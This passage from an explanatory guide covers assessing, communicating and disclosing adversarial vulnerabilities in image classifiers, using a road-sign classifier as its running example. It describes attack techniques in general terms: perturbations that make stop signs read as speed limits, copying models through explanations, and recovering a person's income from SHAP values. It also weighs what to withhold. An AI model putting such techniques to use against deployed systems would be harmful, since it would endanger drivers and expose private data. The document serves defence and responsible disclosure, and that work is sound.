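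AIVSS separates the two uses but distinguishes poorly between agents. It rates all ten of OWASP's worked examples "High" or "Critical", although their CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4. For a classifier, CVSS with environmental metrics is probably the best of the three, provided that the measured failure rates are reported alongside it.

### Does the classifier need to be robust at all?

A high rating doesn't always mean the developer should harden the model. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue that most companies have no immediate need for attack-resistant models, because attacks are unlikely or other safeguards are cheaper.

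They compare the expected cost of errors with and without hardening. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost through hardening, and p is the share of inputs that attackers have altered. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error under attack costs c_a. Their calculation assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the hardened model does no worse on attacked inputs than on others. Leaving aside training costs, hardening then pays off if

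c_a / c_n > (1 − p) z / (p (A − z))

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this simplifies to z < pA. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, hardening must lower accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points to meet this condition.

In practice, hardening usually lowers accuracy by more. With the average loss of 7.59 points in Bunzel's catalogue, attackers would have to alter 8% of all inputs before hardening reduced the total number of errors. If they altered one in 100,000, an error under attack would have to be about 8,700 times as harmful as an ordinary one for hardening to be worthwhile. The calculation favours hardening by assuming that it stops every attack, which no hardened model does.

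Raff and colleagues also sort attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They consider white-box attacks impractical, because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm. Black-box and grey-box attacks on inputs are realistic but less effective. In one study they cite, grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

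Many of their alternatives have nothing to do with the model. A company can require an account before anyone may send inputs, add fixed rules, retrain often enough that old attacks stop working, or check a random sample of answers by hand. In one of their eight case studies, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a Chinese tax office's face check and issued fraudulent invoices for $77 million. In-person registration and a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face classifier.

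The argument is convincing for the photo archive, but the car falls under their exceptions. They recommend robust models where attackers can take the product apart, as happened with the antivirus program Cylance, which anyone could install at home. Anyone can also buy a car, or a used part from one, and try to extract the classifier. Another exception covers companies that supply models for other companies' products, as the supplier of the road-sign classifier does.

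The general claim is also open to doubt. The probabilities of attack come from the researchers' own judgement, and few attacks may have been observed partly because a successful attack can look like an ordinary error and go undetected. The researchers in the phishing study from NIST's taxonomy looked for adversarial examples and found them, but saw no sign of gradient methods. This supports Raff and colleagues' claim about methods, but not their claim that attacks are rare.

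An error caused by an attack may also be more harmful than it first seems. A missed stop sign is equally dangerous whatever the cause, but an attacker can choose the most dangerous junction, and one altered sign could fool every passing car with the same classifier. The probability of attack will also change over time. Raff and colleagues themselves expect attacks on models to become the easiest route once companies have fixed their other weaknesses, so they want long-term plans to include robustness. OWASP argues that AI can increasingly turn a description of a weakness into a working attack, at least against agents, which would make this happen sooner.

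The map check, the car's cheaper safeguard, is still untested. If it caught 90% of the errors on attacked stop signs, the attack success rate for the whole system would fall from 64% to about 6%. It would be hard to get the rate that low by retraining.

### How to state a rating

A single score doesn't show the likelihood and harm behind it. The car scored only 3.4 out of 10, even though the harm was the worst possible, because the likelihood was about one in three. An attack that always worked but did a third as much harm would get almost the same score. A colour or a one-word label leaves out even more; AIShield's "Critical", for example, doesn't show the extreme pixel budget behind it.

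A label can also change without any new evidence. AIVSS allows a factor M of 0.83 for safeguards that nobody has validated, so an untested map check could lower the car's score from 7.8 to 6.5 and its label from "High" to "Medium". In the same document, OWASP tells assessors to assume no reduction unless they can show that a safeguard works, so two careful assessors might score the same car differently.

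The scores are less precise than their decimals make them look. OWASP advises against ranking weaknesses by decimals within a band and against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not be the same size as the step from 9 to 10. An average could also hide one very dangerous weakness among several trivial ones.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* requires anyone who publishes a score to include the string of answers behind it. A vulnerability report can follow a similar rule. It should rate one use at a time and put the attacker, the measured failure rate, the expected harm and the safeguards next to the rating, along with whatever would change it. If the rating comes from a published scale, the report should also give the version and the individual answers. For the road-sign classifier, the two entries could read:

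- **Driver assistance on public roads: high, provisional.** An attacker who knows the model and can alter the picture inside the car turns 64% of correctly read stop signs into errors. The car acts on the classifier alone, so an error could kill someone. Nobody has tested stickers on real signs, which require no access to the car. A map check would lower the rating if it passed its own test.
- **Sorting of archived photographs: low.** Any contributor could alter a picture before uploading it, but has little to gain, and staff can move a misfiled photograph. The rating would rise if the authority began to supply the sorted photographs as training data for driving software.

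## Writing for readers who are not specialists

The ratings for the road-sign classifier are short, but a purchasing manager may still misread "turns 64% of correctly read stop signs into errors". The figure describes stop signs under attack. A manager who takes it as a forecast that the car will miss 64% of stop signs on an ordinary drive could make a bad decision even though the figure is correct.

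Researchers have studied how people read model cards, AI labels and heat maps. Some tested whether readers understood a document or could use it, but many only asked what readers thought of it. Opinions are weaker evidence, because people can like a document that doesn't help them.

### A short card or a long report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a conventional report. Both covered an AI system's purpose, data, accuracy, benefits, risks and safeguards, but the report went into more detail. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public selected to match the US population by age, sex and race.

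Each participant read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They read a card for one system and a report for the other. After reading each document, they wrote an e-mail supporting or opposing the system. Two of the researchers graded the e-mails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

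| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail grade with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| E-mail grade with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report, out of 100 | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card, out of 100 | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

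The times include both reading and writing. The card did better on every measure, and the specialists' grades improved more than the public's. But the public liked the card most, so preference was a poor guide to how much it helped.

The grades measure whether people could find information and use it in an argument, which is close to what a buyer has to do, but not whether they understood it. To get a 5, an e-mail needed a clear recommendation and arguments about several topics, such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards. The card has a heading for each of these topics, so a participant could do well by taking one item from under each heading.

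Short documents have drawbacks too. One developer worried that the card left out something important, and other participants wanted more explanation. Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts short and long model cards. Readers' impressions were that the long version was harder to understand, but that the AI system was slightly less trustworthy after reading the short one. Slightly lower trust in the system may be appropriate after reading a vulnerability report.

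A label with a single grade is even shorter. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners two labels for image classifiers, modelled on the energy labels for household appliances.

| | MobileNetV3Small | EfficientNetB4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Accuracy | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| "Corrupted Robustness" | 59.3% | 68.4% |
| Running time | 1.29 s | 2.35 s |

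"Corrupted Robustness" presumably means accuracy on pictures with ordinary damage such as blur, not on attacked ones. The overall letter grade also includes speed and power use, and the smaller model does better on both. A buyer who looked only at that grade would choose the classifier that makes more mistakes on both kinds of picture. The interviewees thought labels would help people without AI expertise decide quickly, although some misunderstood parts of the labels. But 15 of the 16 had already used or built AI systems, and the researchers recorded their opinions but did not test their decisions.

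### Jargon and interactive cards

*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of documenting a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative: a standard model card; a Robustness Gym report, which breaks performance down by groups of inputs; and an interactive card, on which readers could try their own sentences or define their own groups. Ten specialists in language models, AI ethics and related fields said what they thought as they read all three. The researchers then built a working interactive card and evaluated it with analysts who use such models at work but have no formal training in them. The two studies had 30 participants in total.

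The specialists expected the language to be a problem. One said that terms like "precision" and "recall" would confuse a lay reader. Another wanted the card to "tell me what to look at", and a third wanted to know why the results mattered. Crisan and colleagues concluded that interactivity, plain language, visual cues and warnings can help non-experts navigate the card. However, the study collected impressions and did not test comprehension, and the specialists were guessing how other people would react to jargon.

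An informal survey in Hugging Face's *User Studies* was less favourable to interactive cards. Its eight respondents included a lawyer, an executive assistant and two engineers. They found a standard card concise and readable, but most found an interactive card by one of Crisan's co-authors overwhelming. Several suggested offering a basic card and adding the interactive one for more advanced readers. That would suit a vulnerability report, because the developer might want to explore the results but the buyer probably wouldn't.

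*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also provides some evidence on jargon from non-experts themselves. In the study, 61 non-experts learned how language models work using one of two interactive tools. One tool, also called PatchLens, taught hardly any technical vocabulary. Only three of its 32 users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with 13 of the 29 who used the other tool. PatchLens users also did better than chance on every topic in a quiz afterwards, but there was no clear difference in quiz results between the tools. Using fewer technical terms therefore made the material less daunting but did not demonstrably improve understanding.

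PatchLens users overestimated their knowledge of six of the nine topics, and the overestimate was largest on the three they knew least about. An author who asks a buyer "Is this clear?" may therefore get a confident yes even if the buyer has misunderstood the report.

### How people misread heat maps

Some readers will never have used a heat map. In an earlier workshop by Lincroft and colleagues, ten of the 13 participants, all philosophy graduate students, said they were only slightly familiar with heat maps or not at all. Lincroft and colleagues also write that people misread such explanations by attributing "causal meaning to highlighted regions the model does not rely on", though the study they cite found something narrower.

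In that study, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews. Each word had a red background, and a deeper red stood for more influence on an AI system. The workers rated the importance of one word per sentence from 1 to 7. The experiment tested whether they read the colours correctly. It could not show whether people thought a model relied on words it ignored, because the researchers had chosen the colours at random and no real model was involved.

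Colour affected the workers' ratings far more than anything else. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were higher for strongly positive or negative words. The workers seem to have confused what mattered to the system with what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was hard to see why punctuation would matter.

Word length also made a difference in a German version with 25 people and in a third study with 60 people that used scores from a real attribution method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the same with SHAP values on Wikipedia texts. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with bar charts, the effect of word length disappeared. If people read pictures in a similar way, they may overrate a large highlighted area and dismiss a highlighted patch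 of sky because they would not look there themselves. This is a guess, because none of these experiments used pictures.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 studies of heat maps on images, gives better support for the claim about causes. In one study, by Kim and colleagues, people could not always tell from the maps whether a classifier had used the picture itself or a caption in it. In another, by Balayn and colleagues, people wrongly assumed that the features highlighted in correctly classified pictures were relevant and that those highlighted in misclassified pictures were not. The warning in *PatchLens* is therefore reasonable, although the source it cites doesn't establish it.

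Of the studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people's performance with and without heat maps. The maps helped in at least one respect in 26 studies, made no difference in 33, and did harm in 14, with some studies counted more than once. They were most useful for detecting when a classifier relied on the wrong thing. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw heat maps were less likely to recommend a biased classifier for sale, although they did not reject it completely.

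Heat maps did not help explain why a classifier confused two similar classes, such as two species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers. A carmaker who wants to know why a road-sign classifier reads "stop" as "speed limit" could have the same problem.

Even when heat maps improve understanding, the gain can be small. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Participants first saw examples of the network's successes and mistakes, and half also saw heat maps for those examples. Participants earned a bonus for each correct prediction. Those who saw heat maps were right 60.7% of the time and those who didn't were right 55.1% of the time, while guessing would have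 given 50%. The difference between the groups was less than one photograph in 14.

### What readers make of attacks

Almost no studies have tested attack reports with the people who must decide how to respond. The closest work covers only part of the problem.

McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, installed a smart heating system in ten homes and attacked it while 18 people lived with it. The study lasted seven weeks. The system learned how warm people wanted a room to be at different energy prices, starting from a simple rule:

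target temperature = 22 − 0.245 × energy price

If an attacker made the price look 10 units lower than it was, this rule would raise the temperature by about 2.5 degrees. The researchers simulated such attacks and also inserted false training data. Residents could see charts of what the system had learned and a plain-language log of changes.

McAreavey and colleagues used interviews, diaries and usage logs to study what residents understood and did. The residents made only limited use of the explanations, although some used them to work out what had gone wrong. They also seemed to understand their system better than people in earlier research understood theirs. The heating system was not a classifier and nobody received a written report, but if people pay little attention to explanations of an attack on their own heating, an author can't count on a busy buyer to find the main result in an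 annex.

*Panda or not Panda?* (You, Tse and Zhao, 2023) presents AdvEx, a tool for teaching people about attacks. It displays a classifier's accuracy before and after an attack and lets users examine individual pictures. The researchers tried it with 12 novices and seven specialists or teachers, and report that it was highly effective for learning and enjoyable to use. But the novices were new only to attacks, and the tool is for people who already have a background in machine learning, so a purchasing manager would probably need more help.

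As You and colleagues also explain, example pictures can mislead. Readers learn little from seeing an attacked picture beside its original if the two look identical. If the changes are obvious, as they often are on black-and-white digits, people may think they could always spot an attack.

Two of the studies in Müller's review used attacked pictures. Folke and colleagues found that heat maps helped people predict a classifier's wrong answers, and helped more with attacked pictures than with ordinary mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to decide for themselves what each picture showed. Heat maps made people less accurate when the pictures were attacked and the classes were hard to tell apart, perhaps because the maps made them more likely to accept the classifier's wrong answer. Both studies tested judgements about single pictures, but a buyer has to judge a whole classifier.

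Advice on writing vulnerability reports has to draw on research about other kinds of documents. Writers should test a summary on a few intended readers before sending it.

### The road-sign summary, badly and well

Suppose the testers have to summarise their results for the carmaker's purchasing manager. A poor first draft might look like this:

> The classifier correctly identifies 62% of images when an attacker knows how the model works and can change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. This is competitive with leading published models. Under the same attack, it correctly identifies 35% of stop signs. The attack success rate across all signs is also 35%. A heat map shows that the edge of the sign contributes to the model's errors. The overall risk is medium, and the classifier is suitable for deployment with appropriate safeguards.

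A better version contains fewer results and more of what the manager needs:

> **It is not safe for a car to act on this classifier (version 1.0) alone, because someone who knows how it works and can alter the camera picture inside the car can make it misread most stop signs.** The testers made small changes to 200 photographs of stop signs. A person would still see a stop sign in every one. The classifier read 192 of the 200 correctly before the changes and 70 afterwards. It mistook 104 of the altered signs for speed limit signs. (*Picture: two bars of equal length, each standing for 200 stop signs, with 192 coloured in for "before the attack" and 70 for "after the attack".*) Nobody has tested stickers or paint on real signs. An attacker could use them without getting into the car, so they may be the greater danger. Before you buy, it is worth asking the supplier to test stickers on real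 signs, and to test whether checking each answer against a map catches the errors. Page 2 has the results for all four kinds of sign. The annex describes the attacks and how to repeat the test.

The draft ends with a recommendation that nobody could act on, because it doesn't name the safeguards. The revision opens with a decision and its conditions in the same sentence, so the manager will see the conditions even if they read nothing else. The conditions also make clear that the failures happen under attack, not on every drive.

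The draft uses 35% for both the attack success rate on all signs and the robust accuracy on stop signs. Bogucka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who are weak with numbers understand risks better as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". The revision uses counts out of the same 200 signs, so the manager can compare 192 with 70 directly. It leaves out the 62% because that figure hides the weakness on stop signs.

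Published models were tested on other pictures and other classes, so their figures don't show whether 62% is good for road signs. The revision therefore drops the comparison. A carmaker choosing between two suppliers would need both classifiers tested on the same signs with the same attacks.

The risk label "MEDIUM" leaves out the attacker, the use and the harm. Printing it in colour wouldn't fix this. Bogucka and colleagues report that red increases perceived risk, but that people often can't tell whether orange or yellow is the more serious. If the carmaker's procedures require a label, the testers can use the rating from the exposure assessment, "high, provisional", with the reasons next to it.

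The draft uses a heat map to support a claim about confusion that no experiment could disprove. The revision has a single picture, which shows only the fall from 192 to 70. The result about the edge of the sign is for the developer, who can act on it. It needs a separate picture, with the edge strip outlined on a stop sign beside three bars that compare the errors caused by changing that strip, the lettering and random patches.

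Images of a stop sign before and after the attack would support a different claim, that a person can hardly see the change. If the testers include such a pair, they should state that claim in the caption.

The draft doesn't mention stickers, so the manager may assume that the classifier can cope with them. The revision includes a note directly below the results that nobody tested stickers. Lincroft and colleagues recommend stating what a result cannot establish where people read the result. Their advice is for teaching tools, but it applies just as well to a page that a manager may read only once.

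Specialists use "white-box", "ASR" and "L∞" as shorthand, but few other readers will understand these terms. The revision replaces "white-box" with a description of what the attacker knows and can do, and replaces the pixel limit with a statement that a person would still see a stop sign. The exact terms and settings belong in the annex, because an engineer needs them to repeat the test.

The road-sign report can have three layers: the summary, the completed one-page template with the results by class, and the annex with attacks, settings and component findings. The same number should mean the same thing in every layer, so that an engineer who looks up the manager's "70 of 200" finds it in the table. This layout takes little extra work and lets each reader stop at a suitable point. Some participants in Bogucka's experiment preferred the long report because they wanted its detail, and the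 card carried a code that linked to a full report. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues argue that short labels for medical AI also need links to more detailed information, though their article is not a reader study.

The summary also covers only one use. The roads authority that sorts archived photographs needs a separate summary, which might begin, "You can use this classifier to sort photographs if staff can correct mistakes and nobody uses the results to train driving software." If the authority received the carmaker's version, it might reject a classifier that is good enough for sorting photographs.

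## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

In the road-sign report, an attacker who changes only a strip along the edge of a stop sign fools the classifier on 45% of the signs it had read correctly. This result shows a developer where to start a repair and an attacker where to make changes. Leaving it out would slow both down, so the testers have to decide, for each finding, who should get it and when.

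### How an explanation reaches an attacker

Most research on this conflict looks at explanations that a running service gives its users, such as the reasons for refusing a loan. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 articles and describes such explanations as an additional target for attackers. A narrower review, *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, September 2026), compares 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model (13 studies), find out whether a record was in its training data (nine) or reconstruct a private record (four), with one study counted in two groups.

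The savings can be large. In one study, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted class. Reconstructing a private record can be simple arithmetic. In a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value of a feature is

φ = w × (x − average)

Here w is the feature's weight and x is the person's value. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 points per thousand euros of income, and the average income is 40,000 euros. If a customer's SHAP value for income is −6, the customer earns 40 − 6/0.5 = 28 thousand euros. An attacker can learn the weight and the average by submitting made-up applications.

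Other results are much weaker. One method for identifying training records found 5.1% of them in one data set while wrongly flagging 1% of other records, but it did little better than guessing in several other tests. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe. They also warn that many studies added explanations and improved the attack method at the same time, so the explanations account for only part of the attack's greater success.

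They distinguish five paths by which an explanation reaches an attacker. The last column applies them to a vulnerability report.

| Path | How the attacker gets the explanation | Does a published report open it? |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service explains its answers to the attacker's own queries | No, unless an online demonstration comes with it |
| Attacker-derived | The attacker works it out from the model's answers | No, and withholding the report does not close it |
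| Secondary disclosure | Someone shares, leaks or steals an explanation of another person's record | Yes, if it prints attributions for real people |
| Privileged access | The attacker uses data from training or debugging | Only if it includes the developer's internal data |
| Released global artifact | The owner publishes a simplified model that imitates the original | Yes, if such a model comes with it |

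The carmaker's one-page summary creates none of these risks. A few printed heat maps of road signs would reveal little, but a data file with the gradients for all 800 pictures could help someone copy the classifier. In a report on a loan or medical classifier, even one worked example could expose a customer or patient, so the testers should use an invented person. Blurring the explanations may not be enough to prevent copying. In one study, slightly altering them changed the accuracy of a copied model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

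Oksuz and colleagues leave out attacks that cause wrong answers, but Awal, Rochan and Roy (2024) found in *Investigating Adversarial Attacks in Software Analytics via Machine Learning Explainability* that explanations can make those attacks easier too.

### Arguments for publishing and for holding back

The best argument for openness is that buyers cannot protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. A carmaker that doesn't know the classifier can fail on stop signs may let the car act on the classifier alone. But this argument supports disclosing only part of the report. To plan a check against map data, the carmaker needs to know how often the classifier fails on stop signs and which signs it mistakes them for. It doesn't need the altered pictures or the number of the weakest channel.

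A second argument is that attackers can find weaknesses without help. This is often true of attackers who can query the classifier, since black-box attacks need so few queries. A report may be more useful to someone with less skill or access. Testers can measure how much a finding helps by adapting the comparison that Oksuz and colleagues recommend for explanations:

help to the attacker = success with the finding − success without it, for the same number of queries

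Suppose a black-box attack with 500 queries fools the road-sign classifier on 38 of 96 stop signs when it searches the whole picture, and on 41 when it starts at the edge strip. Publishing the strip's location would then help attackers very little. If searching the whole picture fooled the classifier on only 10 signs, the location would help attackers much more, and the testers should withhold it for now.

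Secrecy can also hide poor work. Carlini could not have found the bugs behind Sabre's robustness figures without the evaluation code. This is a good reason for developers to show their evaluation code to someone independent, such as a regulator or a laboratory chosen by the buyer. They can do this without publishing everything.

However, a classifier may have no quick patch. With ordinary software, the details of a flaw become less dangerous as users install the update. Retraining a classifier takes longer, may weaken its performance on other classes and may not work. This justifies delaying disclosure, but waiting for a complete fix could keep the weakness secret for as long as the product is on sale. It is more realistic to wait for a safeguard outside the model, such as the map check.

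A weakness may also carry over to similar models, so publishing the altered pictures could harm companies that had no warning. Stevinson and colleagues found in small models that how often this happens depends on how similar the models are inside. Testers can try the altered stop signs on a few publicly available road-sign classifiers. If many fail, the testers should hold back the pictures but warn the other developers sooner.

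### Coordinated disclosure and its poor fit

Software security has a standard compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the product's owner privately, the owner gets time to prepare a fix, and then the two publish the flaw and the fix together. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass information between them.

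*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) examines how vulnerability disclosure would work for machine learning. Its main example is a notice from CERT, where two of the four researchers worked, warning that an attacker can force errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there was no one to notify. There was also no list of products that used it and no known fix to wait for. Machine learning researchers also usually published attacks without warning anyone first.

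The road-sign classifier is an easier case because it has a supplier, a version number and a list of customers. The lack of a fix is still a problem, and so is finding everyone affected, since a customer may have retrained the model and passed it on.

An outside tester may have no public way to report a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Only five policies mentioned adversarial examples, and four of the five accepted them.

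Piao and colleagues also collected the companies' reasons for refusing reports on AI. The most common were that the reporter had shown too little impact (eight companies) and that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Two companies said they could not patch the problem. A tester can answer the first objection by describing the harm, such as a car driving through a junction. Being unable to patch a problem is no reason to refuse a report, because customers can still add a safeguard. Testers working under contract should agree on the disclosure terms before they start, when nobody knows how bad the results will be.

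### One form for many recipients

When a flaw affects several companies, the reporter usually has to fill in a different form for each. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

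After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they built a common form, which they presented in June 2026. It starts with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

For the stop-sign weakness, the answers are no, yes and no. The first two answers determine which questions come next. A yes to the third stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material can be illegal. Only six fields are required, and the longest route has 30. The reporter can download the finished report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically.

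Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their system doesn't store reports, although the recipients do. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. It was designed mainly for general-purpose AI, so its list of recipients may not include a small supplier of road-sign classifiers. Each form describes only one flaw, so a researcher could use it to alert a company to the stop-sign problem, but it can't replace the vulnerability report.

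### Should a model get a CVE identifier?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each software flaw a number. Many companies use these numbers to decide what to patch. Spring and colleagues explain that US federal agencies usually have to fix only flaws that have a CVE number.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never receive a CVE number. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model for a number to help users fix it. It answers no to both for nearly all attacks, including one that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In its view, the model worked as trained, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit such inputs. The one exception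 it allows is a deliberately poisoned model, because users can look for that particular file.

Spring and colleagues had considered the question earlier, in two thought experiments. In the first, they imagined giving the weakness in gradient descent a catalogue number. The catalogue's rules seemed to require one, but several of the researchers and CERT's analysts thought the problem was a general type of weakness, which belongs in a different catalogue. Organisations that must promptly fix every numbered flaw would also have had no patch to install.

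The second experiment assigned vulnerability numbers to trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two widely used person detectors. An entry for those models could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras. However, every trained model at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open entry. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

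They also mention a case that is awkward for NVIDIA. Apple's Face ID has a CVE entry for a flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA could reply that the entry is for the Face ID application, but Apple repaired the models.

NVIDIA is right that a CVE number adds little if it only records that attackers can fool a classifier. But the weakness on stop signs is specific to version 1.0 of the road-sign classifier. If only the carmaker's application received a number, the supplier's other customers might never hear about the weakness. A number for the model would become useful once the supplier had a better version, because every customer could learn from it that they should update. Until then, the vulnerability report is more informative, since a CVE entry doesn't have to include the attack success rate.

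### What buyers do with partial information

A public summary that leaves out the details is useful only if people choose better with it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested partial disclosure in a simulated market with 330 participants. Each participant made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. They could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

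Some participants got no information about the systems, and others saw an accuracy label for each. All the good systems had a high-accuracy label, but so did a third of the poor ones. With G good and P poor systems, the chance that a system with this label was good was

G / (G + P/3)

The last column converts the participants' extra earnings into correct answers.

| Poor systems, of ten | Good systems among those with a high-accuracy label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions, compared with no label |
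|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0.3 (could be chance) |

The labels did not make people use AI more often, but they helped them avoid poor systems. Another 30 participants faced nine poor systems and one good one. They also saw a label for data quality, which let them identify the good system with certainty. They gained about three correct answers per ten decisions. They still handed only 58% of their decisions to AI, although the good system was right far more often than most people.

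Erlei and colleagues also conclude that people use the accuracy label less well when poor systems are common. They write that with nine poor systems, the share of poor choices was 55 percentage points too high. But someone who chose only among systems with a high-accuracy label would already have picked a poor one 75% of the time, so the excess can't have been more than 25 points. Much of the decline probably occurred because the label is less informative when most of the systems that carry it are poor.

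The experiment did not cover robustness, and its participants were not professional buyers. But it suggests that one figure can improve people's choices if weak products rarely score well on it. Classifiers that are weak under attack would often score well on accuracy measured without one, so the public summary needs to include the result under attack.

Real sellers react to labels, which the simulated sellers could not do. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which visible hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, and other research in which public report cards led healthcare providers to be selective about patients. A developer might similarly harden its classifier only against the published test.

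### Three versions of the road-sign report

The testers can divide the report into three versions, each containing everything in the one before:

- The public summary is for anyone, including pedestrians and journalists. It appears as soon as the deployers have a safeguard in place, and at the latest 90 days after the developer receives the report.
- The deployer's version goes to the carmaker, the roads authority and the regulator within a week of the developer receiving the report. They agree to keep it confidential but may still warn people in danger.
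- The developer's reproduction package goes to the developer on the first day. The regulator and a laboratory chosen by the buyer can also use it, under the same confidentiality terms.

These periods are suggestions for the contract, and any legal duty to report sooner takes precedence. The table shows the version in which each item first appears.

| Item | First appears in | Reason | When to publish |
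|---|---|---|---|
| Model version, tester, payer and date | Public summary | Identifies the product and any conflict of interest | By day 90 |
| What the attacker knows and can change | Public summary | Without it, people may take the failures for everyday errors | By day 90 |
| Overall results (768 and 496 of 800 correct) and stop signs (192 and 70 of 200) | Public summary | People need the main result, and an attacker would try stop signs anyway | By day 90 |
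| Exposure ratings for the car and the archive, with reasons | Public summary | The same weakness matters far more in the car | By day 90 |
| Untested: stickers, poisoned data, camera and cropping | Public summary | Prevents false confidence; stickers are already well known | By day 90 |
| Advice not to let a car act on the classifier alone | Public summary | Readers can act on it without technical details | By day 90 |
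| Results for the other three classes, other budgets and certified accuracy | Deployer's version | Helps in choosing safeguards; of little use to an attacker | After one year |
| Wrong answers, including 104 stop signs read as "speed limit" | Deployer's version | Needed for the map check, but shows which error is easiest to cause | Once the map check passes its test |
| Names, settings and software versions of the attacks | Deployer's version | Lets engineers judge the test; the standard attacks are already public | After one year |
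| Checksum and list of unaltered test pictures | Deployer's version | Confirms that the tested version is the one on sale | After one year, without faces or number plates |
| Proposed remedies and their test results | Deployer's version | An attacker could look for ways around a safeguard | Results once a remedy works; its settings stay private |
| Heat maps, edge-strip test and suspected concepts | Developer's package | Guides the repair, but also shows where to make changes | Once a repaired version is in use, or sooner if the finding gives attackers little help |
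| Channel 9 and other component findings | Developer's package | Only someone who can change the network can use them | When version 1.0 is out of use |
| Test code and random seeds | Developer's package | Needed to repeat the test exactly | With the repaired version, after removing anything that still works against it |
| Altered pictures | Developer's package | Ready to use, and may fool other classifiers | Only after they fail on the repaired version and on similar models |
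| Gradients, activations and attributions for every picture | Developer's package | Could help someone copy the classifier | Not while any version built on the same weights is in use |

The annex promised to the carmaker is therefore split. The carmaker gets the description of the attacks, and the laboratory it chooses can use the code to repeat the test. The developer keeps the component findings.

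The deployer's version will probably leak if enough companies receive it, so it should contain nothing that could cause immediate harm. For that reason, it leaves out the altered pictures. The developer's package needs stricter protection. Oksuz and colleagues recommend encryption, limited access, deletion dates and a log of who opened the files.

The developer should not be able to delay the public summary by saying that a repair is nearly ready. The contract can allow one 30-day extension if the regulator agrees that a safeguard needs the time. If somebody is already exploiting the weakness, or the details have leaked, the deployers should hear the same day and the public summary should appear immediately. Attackers would already have the information, and the summary would at least let a driver switch off the assistance system.

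## Checking that the report is right

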